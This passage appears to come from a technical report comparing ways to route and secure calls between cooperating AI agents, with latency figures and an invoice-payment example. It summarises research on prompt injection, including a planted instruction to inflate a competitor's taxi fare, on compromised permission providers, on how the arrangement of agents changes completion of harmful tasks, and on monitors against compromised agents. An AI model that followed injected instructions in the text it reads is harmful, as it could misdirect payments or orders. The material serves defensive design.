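1. B asks the Provider for permission to contact A.
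2. The Provider checks A's contact policy. If the policy allows the call, the Provider gives B the address of A and a one-time key, and deducts one from the number of keys B may have.
3. B connects to A, and each checks the other's certificate. Both then calculate the same secret from the one-time key and B's own long-term key.
4. A issues a token, encrypted with that secret, which only B can use and which covers a limited time and number of requests.
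5. B sends its requests directly to A with the token attached. When the token runs out, B goes back to step 1.

The Provider can record who asked to contact whom, but it can't read or check what they write. It also can't log individual messages.

The number of requests per token, *Q*, determines how often B has to return. For *m* requests, the added time is

(round trip to the Provider + 7 ms) × ⌈*m*/*Q*⌉,

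where 7 ms is the measured cost of the cryptography and the brackets mean rounding up. With a round trip of 93 ms, 100 requests and ten requests per token, this comes to 0.1 × 10 = 1 second, or 10 ms per request. A token for a single request would raise the total to 10 seconds. Larger quotas are faster but weaken revocation, because blocking B stops only new keys. B can go on using a token it already holds until the token expires or reaches its limit.

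The invoice system would gain little from this saving. Each of its tokens covers one invoice, and each of its seven permitted calls connects a different pair of models. Unless a call needed a retry, each token would be used only once, so the models would have to contact the Provider before every call.

### A proxy beside each model

In a service mesh, the operator writes one set of rules, and a control program distributes it to small proxies that run beside the workloads and enforce it. When the reviewer calls the database model, the request passes through the reviewer's proxy and then the database model's proxy, which checks the caller's certificate against the rules. Istio uses Envoy as its proxy, so its proxies can also read a message and check which tool it names.

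If a proxy crashes, only the model beside it loses its connections. If the control program fails, the proxies can usually keep applying the last rules they received, but an operator can't withdraw a permission until the program recovers. The proxies can inspect messages even though the messages are encrypted between machines.

A mesh has its own weaknesses. It needs network rules to stop programs from bypassing their proxies. It still needs a shared counter to enforce limits for a whole job, and it has to combine log entries from six proxies. Each proxy also runs next to the program it controls. If an attacker takes over the document reader's pod, the proxy there may offer no protection, so the receiver's checks matter most.

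### How the measured systems compare

*IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) tested a design close to a broker with isolated models. Each application runs in its own process with its own language model and memory, and can exchange messages only with a central hub. Ordinary code in the hub relays the messages in fixed formats. The hub also contains a language model that plans which applications to use. When an application asks for another's help, the hub asks the user for permission and adds a warning if the request was not part of the hub's plan.

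In one test, two applications reported taxi fares, and one of them was malicious and contained an instruction to add 10 dollars to its competitor's price. The attack worked when both applications shared one language model, but failed in IsolateGPT because the instruction reached only the malicious application's own model.

Wu and colleagues then ran 1,598 attacks with GPT-4. Without isolation, 20.2 percent succeeded. With isolation, 7.6 percent reached a permission dialog, which always included a warning, and would succeed only if the user approved the request. If users approved half of these requests, 3.8 percent of attacks would succeed, but the tests involved no real users. On ordinary tasks, the systems with and without isolation gave equally correct answers.

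Isolation added less than 30 percent to the time for about three-quarters of ordinary queries. Queries that used several applications took 65.3 seconds on average with isolation and 30.3 without. Planning and fetching stored context accounted for almost all of the difference, about 17 percent of it in the hub and 80 percent in the applications, so relaying messages added very little time. In a sample of the queries, the isolated system cost 1.85 times as much to run because every application had its own planning model.

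Syros and colleagues tested SAGA against eight kinds of attacker. It blocked seven, including one without a certificate, one with an expired token and one with a token issued to somebody else. The eighth had a valid token and could send requests until the token ran out. The tests showed that SAGA enforces its own rules, but none of the attackers tried to mislead the receiving model with text. SAGA would not stop an invoice containing malicious instructions if it arrived in a valid message.

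SAGA added 0.165 seconds per task with the agents and Provider on three continents and ten requests per token. That is about 0.6 percent of the shortest task, a 28-second expense report, and a smaller share of the longer ones.

These results depend on an honest Provider. Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru (2026), in *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries*, carried out 16 attacks from a compromised one. Four of them let agents make contact that a policy forbade. The researchers also built and timed three defences:

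- **Agreement among copies.** Several copies of the Provider must agree on each decision. Surviving *f* compromised copies takes 3*f* + 1 copies, so four for one, whereas surviving a crash takes only three. This version handled about 1 percent of the original number of requests.
- **Monitoring.** A separate program compares the requests the Provider received with the changes in its database. It kept about 95 percent of the original speed and found every attack in the test, though only after a short delay.
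- **Auditing.** Test agents send requests whose correct answers they know. This kept about 85 percent of the speed.

Auditing works well only against an attacker who corrupts a large share of requests. The test made 12 useful checks a minute, and the attacker corrupted 30 percent of requests. If the checks are independent, the chance that this attacker goes undetected for a minute is 0.7¹², or 1.4 percent. For an attacker who corrupts only 1 percent of requests, the chance is 0.99¹², or 89 percent.

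*Decentralized Multi-Agent System with Trust-Aware Communication* (Ding, Twabi and colleagues, 2025) describes DMAS, a system with no central operator. The caller records a hash of its request on a blockchain, a shared log that many computers keep and nobody can edit unnoticed. It sends the request itself over a direct encrypted channel. The receiver checks the request against the hash, does the work, and records a hash of its encrypted reply. The caller gets the key to the reply once it has met a condition such as payment, which the blockchain also records.

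Ding and colleagues argue from its design that the system is secure, but they tried no attacks on it. They timed it with up to 32 simultaneous users on a local test blockchain that added a block every 2 seconds. Apart from the time spent on the blockchain, it was about as fast as a centralized version. But if the request, the reply and the payment each wait up to 2 seconds for the next block, a call takes up to 6 seconds longer. The blockchain entries also identify the caller and receiver, so on a public blockchain anyone could see which companies deal with each other.

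| System | Route of the messages | Security result | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| IsolateGPT | Through a hub | Successful attacks fall from 20.2% to at most 7.6%, depending on the user | Under 30% for three-quarters of queries, about double with several applications |
| SAGA | Direct, after central permission | Seven of eight attackers refused, the eighth limited by its token | 0.165 seconds per task |
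| SAGA with agreement among copies | Direct, after central permission | Withstands one compromised copy by design | About 2.5 seconds per task |
| DMAS | Direct, with hashes on a blockchain | No attacks tried | Waiting time for the blockchain |

The security results can't be used to rank the systems, because IsolateGPT was tested against hostile text, SAGA against callers without valid permission, and DMAS against neither. None of the experiments included a service mesh, so a company that wants one has to measure it on its own calls.

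### Orchestrators in studies of errors and attacks

Several studies compare agents under a central orchestrator with agents that work as equals. Their results apply only partly to brokers, because a broker, unlike an orchestrator, doesn't assign work or combine answers.

The overhead measured for orchestrators does not carry over to brokers, because it consists of extra language-model turns and a broker adds none. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) found similar success rates for agents under an orchestrator (46.3 percent) and agents that debated as equals (47.7 percent). The orchestrated systems needed 27.7 turns per task, 285 percent more than a single agent. Hybrid systems, in which workers could also talk to one another, needed 44.3 turns and did not do significantly better.

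Orchestrators also catch errors, because they compare the workers' answers before combining them. Agents that debate can do the same for one another, while agents that work alone cannot. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) cites the amplification of errors as 17.2 times a single agent's rate for independent agents and 4.4 times under an orchestrator. It explains the gap with a simple model. If each of *n* agents makes an error with probability *p*, and one surviving error spoils the result, the result is wrong with probability

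1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each of *n* agents makes an error independently with probability *p*, and any error makes the result wrong, the probability of a wrong result is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is at most *np*. An orchestrator that catches a share *d* of the errors reduces *p* to *p*(1 − *d*). With six agents and an error rate of 5 percent each, the result is wrong 26.5 percent of the time without an orchestrator checking for errors, and 7.3 percent of the time if the orchestrator catches three-quarters of them.

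The exact factors deserve little weight. A factor of 17.2 is possible in this model only with at least 18 agents. The scaling study also reports an amplification of just 4.6 percent for independent agents, apparently on a different measure. In the invoice system, the benefit comes from the reviewer. A broker that compares fields can help, but it doesn't check whether an answer makes sense.

An orchestrator can spread errors as well. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) treats errors like an infection, which grows at first if

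β × ρ > δ.

Here β is the rate at which agents adopt a neighbour's error, δ is the rate at which they correct one, and ρ is a number calculated from the connections. For six agents with two-way links, ρ is √5, or about 2.2, in a star and 5 when every agent is connected to every other. Errors quickly reached nearly all agents in arrangements with a hub and built up more slowly in decentralized ones, even though the star should be safer judging by ρ alone. This is probably because every worker builds on what the orchestrator writes. A broker writes nothing that other agents build on, but it will still deliver a false statement in a permitted message.

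The studies of attacks are even harder to transfer. In the browser tests by Hagag and colleagues, the star was the most dangerous arrangement when a malicious user made the requests. On desktop tasks it was the safest multi-agent arrangement, completing 9.1 percent of harmful tasks, compared with 13.6 percent for a mesh and 15.9 percent for a chain. A single agent completed 4.5 percent. How the work was divided mattered as much as how the agents were connected. Of two stars tested in the browser, an orchestrator with one worker completed 5 percent of harmful tasks, half as many as a single agent, while an orchestrator with two specialists completed 38 percent.

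*ORBIT* (2026) reports a similar effect for a Qwen model, which completed 17 percent of harmful browser tasks when working alone, 22 percent in a mesh and 36 percent in a star. The paper reuses some of the earlier study's results, so the two are not fully independent. Hagag and colleagues tested no guardrails or policy checks, which are the main reason to have a broker.

*SoK* points out that a single architectural change can alter connections, shared data, authority and oversight at once, so it is often unclear which one caused a result. *ORBIT* describes a monitor that cut the success rate of a compromised agent's attacks by 60 percentage points on coding tasks but had no effect on agents that worked together. An operator who adds an inspection to the broker should therefore test it against each kind of attack separately.

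### What the checks add to a 14-second job

Suppose the invoice system makes each of its seven permitted calls once, one after another, and each takes 2 seconds. The job takes 14 seconds without any checks.

| Addition | Calculation | Added time | Share of 14 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broker, 5 ms per call | 7 × 0.005 | 0.035 seconds | 0.25% |
| Classifier, 0.3 seconds, on two messages with free text | 2 × 0.3 | 0.6 seconds | 4.3% |
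| Classifier on every request and reply | 7 × 2 × 0.3 | 4.2 seconds | 30% |
| Central permission before every call | 7 × 0.323 | 2.3 seconds | 16% |
| The same, with agreement among copies | 7 × 2.452 | 17.2 seconds | 123% |

The times for the broker and the classifier are assumptions. The last two rows use measurements by Laws and colleagues, whose agents, Provider and database were spread over three continents. The same steps would be much faster within one cluster.

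Almost all of the broker's 5 ms would be spent on the network, decryption and the log, since the authorization decision takes microseconds. The payment order takes longer because the broker first stores the log's latest hash in another account. Even if that takes 100 ms, the broker adds 0.135 seconds in total, or just under 1 percent. A service mesh would add a delay in the same range. A request and its reply each pass through two proxies, so at an assumed 1 ms per pass, seven calls take 7 × 4 × 1 = 28 ms longer.

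The delay a broker adds matters more for shorter calls. Five milliseconds is 1 percent of a half-second call but five times the length of a 1 ms exchange. Machines that jointly run one large model exchange data that quickly, so their traffic should stay direct.

An average can also hide slow calls. If one brokered call in a hundred takes a second longer than usual, 1 − 0.99⁷ = 6.8 percent of jobs with seven such calls will contain at least one slow call. The delay hardly matters for invoices, but a customer waiting for an answer will notice it, so an operator should measure the slowest calls as well as the average.

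A classifier also limits capacity. If it handles one message at a time, it can check 200 a minute. Each invoice takes 14 messages, so the classifier can keep up with about 14 invoices a minute, and a criminal who sends hundreds of invoices could create a queue.

### A decision table for three systems

| Question | Favours direct calls | Favours a broker | Favours a mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does outside text reach the models? | No | Yes, and it can influence a model with harmful permissions | Yes, and each owner wants to inspect it on arrival |
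| What can the models do? | Nothing that a rerun can't repair | Move money or data that nobody can get back | A few calls are dangerous and the rest are harmless |
| How many owners are there? | One team, or two parties with a single link | One | Several, with no shared authority |
| How much delay is acceptable? | Less than a few milliseconds per call | A few milliseconds or more | Frequent calls need speed, and rare ones can wait |
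| Who needs a record? | Developers, for finding faults | Auditors or investigators, with all calls in one place | Each owner, with its own copy |

When the answers conflict, the first two questions should carry the most weight. If outside text can influence a harmful action, ordinary code has to check the call before the action happens, even if this adds a few milliseconds. The number of owners comes next, because it determines who could run that code.

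| | Two-model prototype | Invoice system | Two companies' agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside text | None, only the company's own manuals | Suppliers' mail | Every message from the other company |
| Harmful permissions | None | Payments | Orders that bind the company |
| Owners | One developer | One company | Two companies |
| Acceptable delay | A second or two | Three minutes per invoice | Minutes or hours |
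| Record | An ordinary log | Every call, for auditors | A copy at each company |
| Choice | Authenticated direct calls | Broker | A broker at each company and direct calls between the two |

In the prototype, one model searches manuals and another answers questions about them. Implicit trust between them would be enough, but authentication adds little overhead and makes the system easier to change later.

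The invoice system needs the broker because a stranger's text can influence a payment. Even with a classifier checking every message, the job would take 18.2 seconds, far below the three-minute limit. Avoiding false alarms is therefore a better reason than saving time to check only the free text. Letting the reviewer query the database model directly would save only 5 ms per call.

In the third case, a supplier's agent offers goods and delivery dates, and a customer's agent accepts or refuses. Each company sends its agent's calls through its own broker, and the two brokers authenticate each other and exchange messages directly. Each broker applies its own company's rules to both incoming and outgoing messages. Neither holds the other's keys, so if one company's broker is compromised, it can't sign an order in the other company's name.

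The record has to work without a common authority. *The Civilization Framework* (Liu, 2026) proposes that each party keep its own tamper-evident record and that a commitment count only if it appears in both. Both parties must sign anything that changes a commitment, but routine messages need no countersignature. Liu designed the framework for individuals and their agents and expects it to carry over to organisations. So far, only the part that works within one party exists as software.

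Liu also tested how much a false claim from another AI system influences a model. In 1,908 trials with one model, the false claim determined 54.2 percent of answers when it arrived first and the model couldn't check it. The figure was 31.6 percent when the model had already committed to its own answer, and 4.2 percent when it had full means of checking. The results are exploratory because Liu's preregistered check on tool use failed. They still suggest an easy precaution, having the customer's agent look up its own order before it reads the supplier's account.

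For most pairs of companies, two signatures on each order make a blockchain unnecessary. A blockchain helps if one company might refuse to acknowledge a request, because the entry proves that the other committed to the request at a certain time, though not that anyone received it. Otherwise the two brokers can exchange hashes of the day's orders every evening. If an order appears in only one record, an employee phones the other company before anything ships.
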